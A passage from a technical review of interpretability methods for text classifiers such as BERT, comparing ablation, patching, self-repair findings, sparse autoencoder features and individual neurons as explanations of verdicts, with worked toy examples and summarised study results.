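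The fixed probe may itself add redundancy, because its training penalised the sum of the squared weights. If two coordinates are identical, weights of 4 and 4 give a penalty of 32, while 8 and 0 give 64, so training favours spreading the weight over both.

Ablating larger sets did matter for some generators. Blicharz and Grunwald also selected every coordinate that separated the classes well on its own. For MPT-30B, this gave 784 coordinates instead of 61, and ablating them lowered performance by 6.9 points instead of 0.05. The larger set may have included coordinates that duplicate information in the smaller one, so ablating it removed both copies. The paper also describes this test as ablating all the other coordinates, but its figures for the smaller sets match those for ablating the sets themselves.

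The selected coordinates had no simple label. For each generator, Blicharz and Grunwald took the ten coordinates with the largest weights and correlated each with four properties of the text, such as average word length and punctuation. The strongest correlations were between 0.41 and 0.54 in absolute value, so no single property accounted for more than 29 percent of a coordinate's variance. They also write that a coordinate that rises with word length for one generator falls with it for another, but their table does not show this. The correlations with opposite signs belong to different coordinates, and the two coordinates that appear for more than one generator keep the same sign.

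To test BERT itself, a researcher could use a hook to patch a coordinate during the forward pass, let the later layers recompute, and then apply the probe. The patch might have a larger effect if later layers pass it on, or a smaller one if they cancel it.

### Compensation after an ablation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied how later parts of a network cancel the effect of an ablation, which they call self-repair. They worked with language models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. For each attention head, they calculated its direct effect on the correct next word's score. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the new score:

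self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 directly but replacing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. For some heads, the size of the direct effect did not predict the change in the score. Replacing a head that had been helping sometimes raised the score.

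Some of this compensation came from layer normalisation, because removing a head's output usually shortens the residual-stream vector, which reduces the divisor. Rushing and Nanda checked one head in Pythia-160M on the words where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank in 91 percent of cases when they replaced the head's output with output from unrelated text, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation.

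The researchers estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, and treat the figure as a rough indication. Elsewhere, they give 30 percent as a share of the self-repair, which would usually be a smaller amount. The effect could arise at each of BERT-base's 24 normalisations, but the study covers only models that predict the next word.

Feed-forward neurons accounted for another part. Suppose that a later neuron d in the original invented classifier copies the activation of a2 and adds 1·d to the margin. On "not good", the margin is 2 − 4 + 1 = −1. Removing a2 also sets d to zero, so the margin rises by only 3, to +2, even though the direct contribution of a2 is −4.

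Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Neuron d cancels part of the signal from a2 in the intact network and stops when that signal is gone. A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. For one head in Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But the neurons that compensated varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16 percent of the words examined.

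Ablation can make an important component look weak because other components may compensate for its loss. Rushing and Nanda doubt that a component has a single true effect when others fully compensate for it, since one could call it either irrelevant or important but compensated for. They are less worried about studies that only sort components into important and unimportant, because compensation is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest.

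### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair looks noisier than it is because standard ablations change the signal by a different amount on every input. On their account, the compensating units behave like neuron d. They already oppose the signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, so they oppose it less when ablation weakens it.

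Ahmad and colleagues used a task close to text classification. Four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters read a statement and answered "True" or "False". Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact, such as the city named. They kept only pairs that the model judged correctly. The margin was the average score of the words for the correct answer minus the average score of the words for the wrong one.

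One feed-forward neuron in Llama 3 8B, and two in each of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had a large effect on the verdict. Replacing these core neurons' activations with those from the partner statement lowered the combined margin for the two statements by 52.7 to 56.6 percent. This swap removes support for the right answer and also adds support for the wrong one. If the margin falls in proportion to the change in activation, moving the neurons only to the midpoint between their two activations would lower it by about 27 percent.

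To compare interventions, Ahmad and colleagues express each one as a dose λ. If m is the midpoint between the core neuron's activations on the two statements, Δ is its activation on the partner minus its normal activation, and v is the value that the ablation imposes, then

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's activation. The next table shows the results for two invented pairs and a neuron whose average activation over all statements is 2.2.

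| Activation on the statement | Activation on its partner | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −2 | +0.2 |
| 2.1 | 1.9 | −20 | +2 |

Mean ablation removes most of the signal in the first pair but doubles it in the second. Zero ablation reverses the signal and overshoots in both pairs. For a2 on "not good", with "good" as the partner, zero ablation is a dose of −1. The mean ablation from the previous section, which uses an average of 0.25, is a dose of −0.5. In the frozen-BERT study, the average dose is about 0 for mean ablation and about −1 for patching.

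#### The affine law

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later units contributed to the verdict at each dose. With the core neurons held at the dose, they gave a later unit the activation it takes on the partner statement, where the core had the mirror-image dose, and recorded the fall in the margin. They found that this contribution E followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γ·λ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution at the midpoint, and γ is how strongly it depends on the core. A unit with a negative γ is called a counterweight because it works against the core's signal, and one with a positive γ is called a relay. One counterweight in Qwen2.5 went from −5.7 to +8.7 as the core's signal was weakened and then reversed.

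The test covered 81 units, or directions, that a core could reach. Some were feed-forward neurons, and others were directions in the weights of attention heads or feed-forward blocks. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted those at +½ and −½, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Beyond −1, the response levelled off.

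The network's weights gave some independent support, as the slope tended to be larger when the core's output column more closely matched a later unit's input weights (rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 within each model). Changes in normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. But the interventions differed, and swapping a neuron's activation does not necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm the way removing an attention head does.

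The results are good evidence that the opposition exists before the ablation, at least for these units. They are weaker evidence for an exact linear law, since many smooth curves look nearly straight over a short range, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers selected units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the count of 68 out of 81 does not come from a typical sample of the network. Outside the true-false task, they tested name completion in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law.

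No one has tested whether the law transfers to small classifiers. A fine-tuned BERT applies normalisation in a different order from these models, attends in both directions and has far fewer layers. A test would need pairs of reviews that differ by one word, and a neuron that affects the verdict on them. The researcher would set that neuron to several doses between +1 and −1 and measure the contributions of neurons in later layers.

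### Combinations of activations that no passage produces

A dose between −1 and +1 keeps one neuron within a realistic range, but its value may still not fit the other neurons' activations. In the original invented classifier, a3 is 5 whenever a2 is 1, because both require "not". Add a later neuron

e = ReLU(a2 − a3/5)

with a weight of +5 to the margin. On all four inputs, e is zero, so it never affects a real verdict. Now set a3 to zero on "not good". Neuron e becomes 1, the margin rises from −2 to +3, and the verdict flips.

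The test makes a3 appear necessary, but only because it creates a state that no input can produce. Patching in a3's value from "good" causes the same problem, since that value is also zero and no input produces a3 = 0 together with a2 = 1. Patching a2 and a3 together avoids this and gives a margin of +2.

a3 has a causal role in this network because it keeps e silent, but no choice of words in the passage would reveal that role. Someone who plans to delete neurons therefore needs to account for a3, but someone who only wants to know how the verdict depends on the passage can ignore it.

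Rushing and Nanda warn that networks may behave erratically in such states, because training never exposed them to activations that no input produces. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factors constant during ablation. These precautions limit the change in the length of the residual stream, but neither would prevent the false result for a3. In the frozen-BERT study, taking replacement values from a text of the same kind reduced mismatches but could not rule them out, because the other 9,000 or so coordinates still came from the original text.

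### The dispute over subspace patching

The same problem is central to a dispute about patching directions (weighted combinations of neurons). In subspace patching, a researcher changes the activations only along a chosen direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can make a layer appear to carry a signal that it does not normally carry.

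Their simplest example has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The output always equals x, which reaches it through unit h3. Unit h1 varies with x but cannot affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. Unit h2 could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant.

Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch works as if this direction carried the signal, but h3, which does carry it, has not changed. The output changed because the difference in h1 activated h2.

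Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a bottle of milk. The model had to supply the recipient, the person named only once (here, Mary). The researchers searched the 3,072 feed-forward activations of layer 8 for a direction that encodes which name came first. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as the difference between the two names' scores, and how often the answer changed.

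| What they patched | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of the direction that W_out passes on | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The part that W_out cancels | 0% | 0.0% |

Patching one direction had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, which slightly strengthened the correct preference. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch created a path that the model does not normally use. W_out turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the wide layer cannot affect its output. BERT-base has feed-forward matrices of the same size, so the same minimum applies and patching could have similar effects there.

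In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object to the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues treat h3 as the genuine carrier of the signal in the three-unit example, but Wu and colleagues show that h3 also fails the test of removing the part that W_out cancels. After this removal, patching h3 from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 percent of the effect remains.

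This objection also applies to single neurons. If we split each neuron's axis into the part that W_out passes on and the part it cancels, the first part holds, on average, at most a quarter of the axis's squared length. The test could therefore reject ordinary neurons whose output columns clearly affect the verdict.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed at most 4.2 percent of answers. They treat this as a failure to find any relevant structure. In some of their own work, they report figures around 85 percent. Makelov and colleagues had argued for measuring the change in scores instead, because three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

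The comparison with the whole layer is better evidence for Makelov and colleagues' claim, because it does not rely on splitting the direction. The result could also arise if the layer contained two real signals that cancel when both change, and patching one direction separated them. They discuss this explanation but consider it unlikely, because their analysis suggests that many layers would need to contain such pairs. An analyst who patches a few neurons in a classifier can make the same comparison by also patching the whole layer. If only the small patch changes the margin, the neurons may not affect the verdict in normal use.

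### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Even well-chosen interventions may not lead to a single explanation. In the classifier with twins, suppose we keep a1 and a2 and set the other neurons to zero. The margins on the four inputs become 0, +2, 0 and −2, so every verdict is the same as in the complete network. Keeping a1 and a2′ instead gives the same result, so we can't tell from the verdicts which of these two small circuits is responsible.

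In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained the networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They tested two ways of finding an explanation. The first starts with a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs on its own, and then interprets its neurons as logical steps. The second starts with a possible algorithm and looks for neurons that match its steps under patching, which replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on another input. For instance, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". If a neuron stands for "A or B", patching it should change the network's output exactly as changing the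 value of "A or B" changes the algorithm's output.

Neither method produced a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the outputs without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms matched the network perfectly under patching, and a single algorithm matched it in several places. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible only if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but give different algorithms or place the algorithm in different neurons.

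These networks have very few possible inputs, so there are few chances to rule out a wrong explanation by testing. A BERT classifier receives far more varied inputs, but it also has far more neurons that could be used to build competing explanations. Nobody can list every candidate explanation for a network that large, so the study doesn't show how many would pass the tests.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues say that one could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. Either circuit in the twin example might be enough for changing a verdict. But someone who says that a2, and not a2′, made a review negative is claiming more than the tests support. For people who want a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, or requiring each explanation to pass several kinds of test.

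Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the narrower question of whether two networks use the same procedure, whatever it is. They make variants of each network by changing components that do not matter for the task, then compare the variants' internal vectors. If the two networks use the same procedure, variants of one should resemble the other network about as much as they resemble one another.

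Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers that they had programmed to check whether ten numbers were a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sorted the numbers and two counted them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. A method like this might show whether two fine-tuned BERTs that highlight different words still reach their verdicts in the same way. However, the researcher must first know which components do not matter. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva took this information from earlier circuit studies, which may not have found the only valid circuits either.

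### Readable features in random networks

A network can contain readable features without having learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of Pythia models with random weights produced features that scored well on automatic tests of labels. The paper concludes that high average scores do not prove that the underlying features are interesting, but it does not rule out that autoencoders find something extra in trained models. *Position* (2026) adds that saliency maps (heat maps of input attributions) can also look plausible on an untrained network.

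A neuron can be readable even if its weights are random. Its row of W_in will still have a larger dot product with some token vectors than with others. If the vector for "terrible" happens to point in the row's direction, the neuron will fire on "terrible" in many reviews, and an analyst can label it accurately. But its output column is also random, so the neuron has no learned connection to the negative class.

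An analyst can repeat the labelling on a network with the same design but random weights. If the labels fit its neurons about as well as they fit the trained classifier's, a good fit is not evidence that training produced the neurons' behaviour. For a fine-tuned BERT, a second comparison with the pre-trained model can show whether a neuron already responded to criticism before fine-tuning. A neuron that did may still affect the verdict afterwards, because fine-tuning can change how later layers use it without changing what activates it. Testing whether the neuron affects the classifier's margin requires an intervention on the fine-tuned model.

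## Neurons compared with learned features

A single neuron may be the wrong unit for explaining a verdict. If the same neuron responds to praise and to refund demands, an analyst who removes it removes both signals. Many researchers therefore work with learned features, directions that a second network extracts from a model's activations. Others argue that neurons did badly in earlier comparisons only because researchers tested the wrong kind of neuron.

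### Training a sparse autoencoder

The second network is a sparse autoencoder. It takes a vector x of recorded activations, such as the hidden state at one token, and tries to reproduce it through a hidden layer that is usually wider than x:

f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

The encoder, in the first line, computes the feature activations f. The decoder, in the second, adds up the columns of W_dec, each scaled by one feature's activation. Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise

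loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(sum of the feature activations)

while the classifier's own weights stay fixed. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them.

In the invented classifier for shop reviews, the penalty in the second term favours giving refund demands their own feature. The two neurons had activations of (1, 0) for praise, (0, 1) for a delivery complaint and (1, 1) for a refund demand. Two features that copied the neurons would reconstruct all three patterns exactly, but a refund demand would need both features, with a total activation of 2. If every column has length 1, a third feature whose column points along (1, 1) would need an activation of only about 1.41.

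The autoencoder cannot recover a distinction that the activations have lost, so it would still confuse a refund demand with a review that contains both praise and a delivery complaint.

A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations for each vector.

### Tying features to a class

Neither term of the loss includes the verdict, so training does not assign features to classes. An analyst can assign a feature to the class on which it is most active, but this shows only a correlation. To measure a feature's effect on the verdict, the analyst has to remove it from x̂ and run the rest of the classifier.

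*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ClassifSAE, which trains a TopK autoencoder on one vector per text and adds two terms to the loss. The first term trains a small classifier to reproduce the original model's verdicts from a subset of the autoencoder's features, which concentrates information about the verdict in that subset. The second penalises any feature that activates on more than 10 percent of the texts in a batch.

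The researchers tested seven models, from BERT and DeBERTa to Llama with 8 billion parameters, on AG News, IMDb and two sets of tweets labelled for offensive language or sentiment. They compared ClassifSAE with a plain TopK autoencoder and three other methods that find directions in a vector space: independent component analysis (ICA), ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept. They set each method to find 20 directions, which they call concepts.

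The table gives their results for BERT, averaged over the four datasets. "Verdicts kept" is the share of verdicts that stay the same when x̂ replaces x. "Verdicts flipped" is the share that change when one concept is removed, among texts where it was active. "Text similarity" is how similar the texts that activate the same concept are, as measured by a separate network, Sentence-BERT. The researchers adjusted the similarity scores for differences between datasets.

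| Method | Verdicts kept | Verdicts flipped | Text similarity | Texts that activate a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5% | 2.5% | 0.01 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 0.25 | 38% |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 | 39% |
| Plain TopK autoencoder | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 20% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 | 10% |

The plain autoencoder's features grouped similar texts well but had the least effect on BERT's verdicts, perhaps partly because of redundancy among them. HI-Concept had by far the largest effect, as expected, since it trains its concepts to affect verdicts. The order was different on Llama, where removing a concept flipped 17.6 percent of verdicts with ClassifSAE, 16.0 percent with the plain autoencoder and 7.3 percent with HI-Concept.

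The similarity score favours features that track topics. A feature for negated praise would fire on reviews of films, phones and hotels, and Sentence-BERT might rate those texts as unrelated even if the feature detected negated praise perfectly.

For BERT, Le Bail and colleagues took the CLS vector just before the classification head. Removing a concept from that vector tests how the head uses it, but not how BERT's twelve layers produced it. They also had no single-neuron or single-coordinate baseline, so their results cannot show whether features explain a verdict better than neurons do.

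### Displaying features with SAEfarer

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built SAEfarer, a tool for displaying this kind of feature. Their example is a BERT-base model that sorts AG News articles into four topics. The autoencoder turns each token's 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which only 8 can be active at once.

For each feature, SAEfarer shows snippets of text with the active tokens underlined, and users can type in their own text to see whether the feature fires. A confusion matrix counts the articles that activate the feature by predicted and true class. Another plot shows the average probability of each class at different activation strengths. One feature fires on sports statistics, and the model assigns a high probability to Sports at every activation strength.

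Users can also rank features by figures from the confusion matrix, for example to find the features whose articles the model most often labels Business when the true class is Sci/Tech.

These rankings are correlational, as Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that fires on football scores will rank high for Sports even if, like a3 in the first section's invented classifier, it has no effect on the verdict. The rankings also treat weak and strong activations alike, even though features, like neurons, can mean different things at different strengths. One feature responded to nuclear weapons at its highest activations but to international conflict in general at lower ones. Another fired on the space shuttle at the top of its range and on the verb "shuttled" lower down.

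Five PhD students who worked on interpretability tried the tool. Each explored the news classifier for 30 minutes and then filled in a standard usability questionnaire. The average score was 79 out of 100, which counts as "good". Several wanted to see whole articles, because the snippets sometimes left out words that had influenced the activation. Some could not interpret certain features or reproduce their behaviour with test sentences, and one said that the quality of the autoencoders would limit the tool. These specialists found the displays usable, but the pilot did not measure whether they explained any verdict correctly.

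### Features in detectors of AI text

In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) applied ready-made autoencoders to Gemma-2-2B without fine-tuning the model. They summed each feature's activations over all the tokens of a text and used the totals to train XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to tell human-written texts from machine-written ones.

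Two features in layer 16 worked across many topics and text generators, but did worse than chance on older generators such as Flan and T0. In most cases, checking whether such a feature had fired at all worked about as well as using a fitted threshold.

Overall, the features gave better accuracy than Gemma's raw activations. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder helped by undoing superposition. Two details of the comparison could also have helped the features. Each split in a decision tree uses a single input, which suits units that carry one clean signal. The researchers also averaged the raw activations over tokens but summed the features, so only the feature values grew with the length of the text.

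All of this evidence about detection is correlational. The researchers also intervened by adding a multiple of a feature's decoder column to Gemma's hidden states while it generated text, but this tests the feature's effect on Gemma's output, not on a detector's verdict about existing text. The features' labels are also uncertain. Kuznetsov and colleagues connect one of the two general features with excessive complexity, while Neuronpedia's label for it refers to mathematical expressions.

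In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B as a detector and trained autoencoders on its hidden states. They discarded features whose automatic labels scored poorly and fitted a logistic regression to the rest. One feature the regression relied on for peer reviews fires on double colons after bold headings, a pattern that appeared in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people.

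To test the features, they had a language model rewrite texts to remove one labelled feature at a time, then compared the change in the regression's score with the feature's estimated importance. The rank correlation was 0.62 on a mixed collection of texts and 0.80 on peer reviews. Rewrites that used the whole list of active features changed more verdicts than general rewrites did.

This evidence comes from interventions, but the rewrites changed more than the targeted feature. On the mixed texts, that feature shifted by 0.63 on a normalised scale, while the other features shifted by 0.27. In addition, the score came from the new regression instead of the fine-tuned detector's own output layer. The two had similar F1 scores on familiar texts (96.8 and 98.0 percent), but they could still reach the same verdict for different reasons.

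### An early win for features

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared features with neurons in Pythia-70M, a language model smaller than BERT-base, on choices between verb forms such as "is" and "are". A circuit of fewer than 100 features and error terms (the parts of the activations that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct) accounted for most of the model's preference, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

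They also tested a classifier built on Pythia-70M that read biographies and classified each person as a professor or a nurse. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier had largely learned to detect gender. They set some of its internal units to zero and measured its accuracy on a balanced set of biographies. The gender column shows how often the verdict matched the person's gender, ideally 50 percent.

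| Units set to zero | Profession | Gender | Worst-classified group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Neurons (best-case selection) | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Features (best-case selection) | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Features that a person judged irrelevant | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |

The features clearly outperformed the neurons, but Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of a vector inside the model, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. They trained their autoencoders on hidden states and on the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks, and the neurons in the comparison were coordinates of those same vectors. The table therefore does not show how feed-forward neurons would have performed.

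The result for features also depends on the autoencoder. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeated the profession test with different autoencoders and layers and reported accuracies from 79 to 90 percent. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) found that error terms also affected this classifier's verdict. A more specialised autoencoder revealed further features for gendered names and pronouns.

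### The case for neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier researchers underrated neurons because they read neuron activations after W_out had mixed them together. They repeated the verb test on Llama 3.1 8B, using two measures from Marks and colleagues.

Let m be the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. For a circuit C, m(C) is the average of m when every unit outside C takes its average value. Write m(rest) for the result when only the units in C take their averages, m(none) when all units do, and m(all) for the intact model. Then

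faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the model's preference on its own. Its completeness is 0, because nothing of the preference survives without it. (The name is confusing, since a lower score is better.)

For the first section's invented classifier, m is the negative class's score minus the positive class's, which is 4·a2 − 2·a1. On "not good", m(all) is 2. Over the four inputs, a1 averages 0.5 and a2 averages 0.25, so m(none) is 0.

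| Circuit | m(C) | Faithfulness | m(rest) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | 3 | 1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| a1 and a2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a1, a2 and a3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron a2 alone overshoots because a1, which counts against the negative verdict, is held at its average. Adding the idle neuron a3 changes neither score, so a circuit's size matters as well as its scores.

Arora and colleagues chose each circuit's units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. Circuits of feed-forward activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of feed-forward outputs. With integrated gradients, the activation circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features, but scoring the neurons with RelP closed this gap. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The same neuron at two token positions counts twice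 in these totals.

In tests on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, circuits were also much smaller for activations than for outputs, and activations remained competitive with learned features.

#### Objections to autoencoders

Arora and colleagues object first to reconstruction error. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained failed to reconstruct 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations. If the missing part affects the verdict, the explanation includes a large component that nobody can label. A circuit of neurons has no such remainder, since the neurons are part of the model.

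Their second objection is that learned features can split or absorb one another. In splitting, several narrower features divide one concept, so the number of features depends partly on the autoencoder's size. In absorption, a general feature does not fire in some cases where it should, because a narrower one fires instead. For example, a "complaint" feature might not fire on complaints about refunds because a "refund" feature already covers them. An analyst who looked only at the "complaint" feature would conclude that the classifier had missed the complaint.

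An autoencoder describes the model it was trained on, so anyone who fine-tunes BERT again may also need to train a new autoencoder. Arora and colleagues recommend explaining as much as possible with neurons before adding another network.

#### What the verb test leaves open

The verb sentences follow four templates, and the two sentences in each pair differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural. A review can contain many weak clues in any order, so the classifier's verdict on it may depend on far more neurons. Arora and colleagues also scored neurons without using the second sentence of each pair, and activations still gave the smallest circuits. But those sentences came from the same templates, so this doesn't show that the result holds for ordinary text.

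A small circuit can also be hard to read. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons in the chat version of Llama. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups. Amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. The researchers concede that comprehensive circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

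*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a 20-hour exploratory project on Gemma-2-2B, gives some independent support for this mixed picture. Most neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things, but changing the 100 neurons with the highest activation difference times gradient shifted the score difference between two answers by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons.

### Splitting one neuron's weights

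An analyst can also keep the neuron and divide it into parts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* does this with ROTATE, a method that needs only the model's weights, not text. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector w by the language model's vocabulary matrix gives one number per word. For a neuron with several meanings, these numbers may mix several groups of words.

ROTATE looks for a nearby vector v that gives a few words extreme values and leaves the rest near the average. A statistic called kurtosis measures this, and the method minimises

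loss = −λ·log(1 + kurtosis of v's word scores) + 1 − cosine similarity(v, w)

The last two terms keep v close to the neuron. The method then hides the words that stand out and searches again, 50 times in all. Each v it finds is called a "vocabulary channel".

The researchers tested 100 neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. To ablate a channel, they removed its direction from the neuron's weights:

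w_new = w − (w·v)·v

On the input side, each text was matched to the channel whose direction was closest to that of the input vector. Removing that channel brought the neuron's activation close to zero, while removing one of its other channels left it almost unchanged. The first result partly follows from the method, because the matching picks the channel with the largest dot product with the input, and the activation depends on such dot products. The second is more informative because it suggests that the neuron's channels respond to different texts.

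The researchers had the model turn the neuron's output vector into words. Removing a channel made that channel's words 87 to 90 percent less frequent, while removing a different channel made them 14 to 24 percent more frequent. This shows the channels can be separated in the weights, but the test did not measure how removing one changes the model's answers to ordinary text.

The researchers did not test ROTATE on a classifier, and it is unclear how well the method would work on a fine-tuned BERT. A two-class classification head has no vocabulary over which to measure kurtosis. An analyst could use the vocabulary matrix from BERT's pre-training, but fine-tuning may have moved the hidden states away from it.

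### Comparisons that small classifiers still need

Of these studies, the profession classifier experiment comes closest to comparing neurons with learned features as explanations of a small classifier's verdict, but its neurons were coordinates. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extends the test to Gemma-2-9B, again by removing learned features. On BERT, Le Bail and colleagues compared features only with other learned directions, and Kerrigan and colleagues made no comparison. None of these studies compares autoencoder features with feed-forward activations in a fine-tuned BERT or DistilBERT.

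The Llama result may not carry over to BERT, and one reason is the difference in architecture. Llama and Gemma have gated feed-forward blocks, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have helped make activations sparse. BERT's blocks have no gate, so its neuron circuits could be larger.

A direct test would start with a BERT fine-tuned on film reviews and an autoencoder trained on its feed-forward activations. The researcher would score neurons and features by the same method, using the verdict margin as m, and build circuits of increasing size from each. The researcher would then use new reviews to compare how many units each kind of circuit needs to reach the same faithfulness and completeness, with and without the autoencoder's error term. People who saw only the units' labels could then predict which way the margin would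 move when a unit was removed. These predictions matter because a circuit of 200 neurons might be much harder to understand than a circuit of 200 features.
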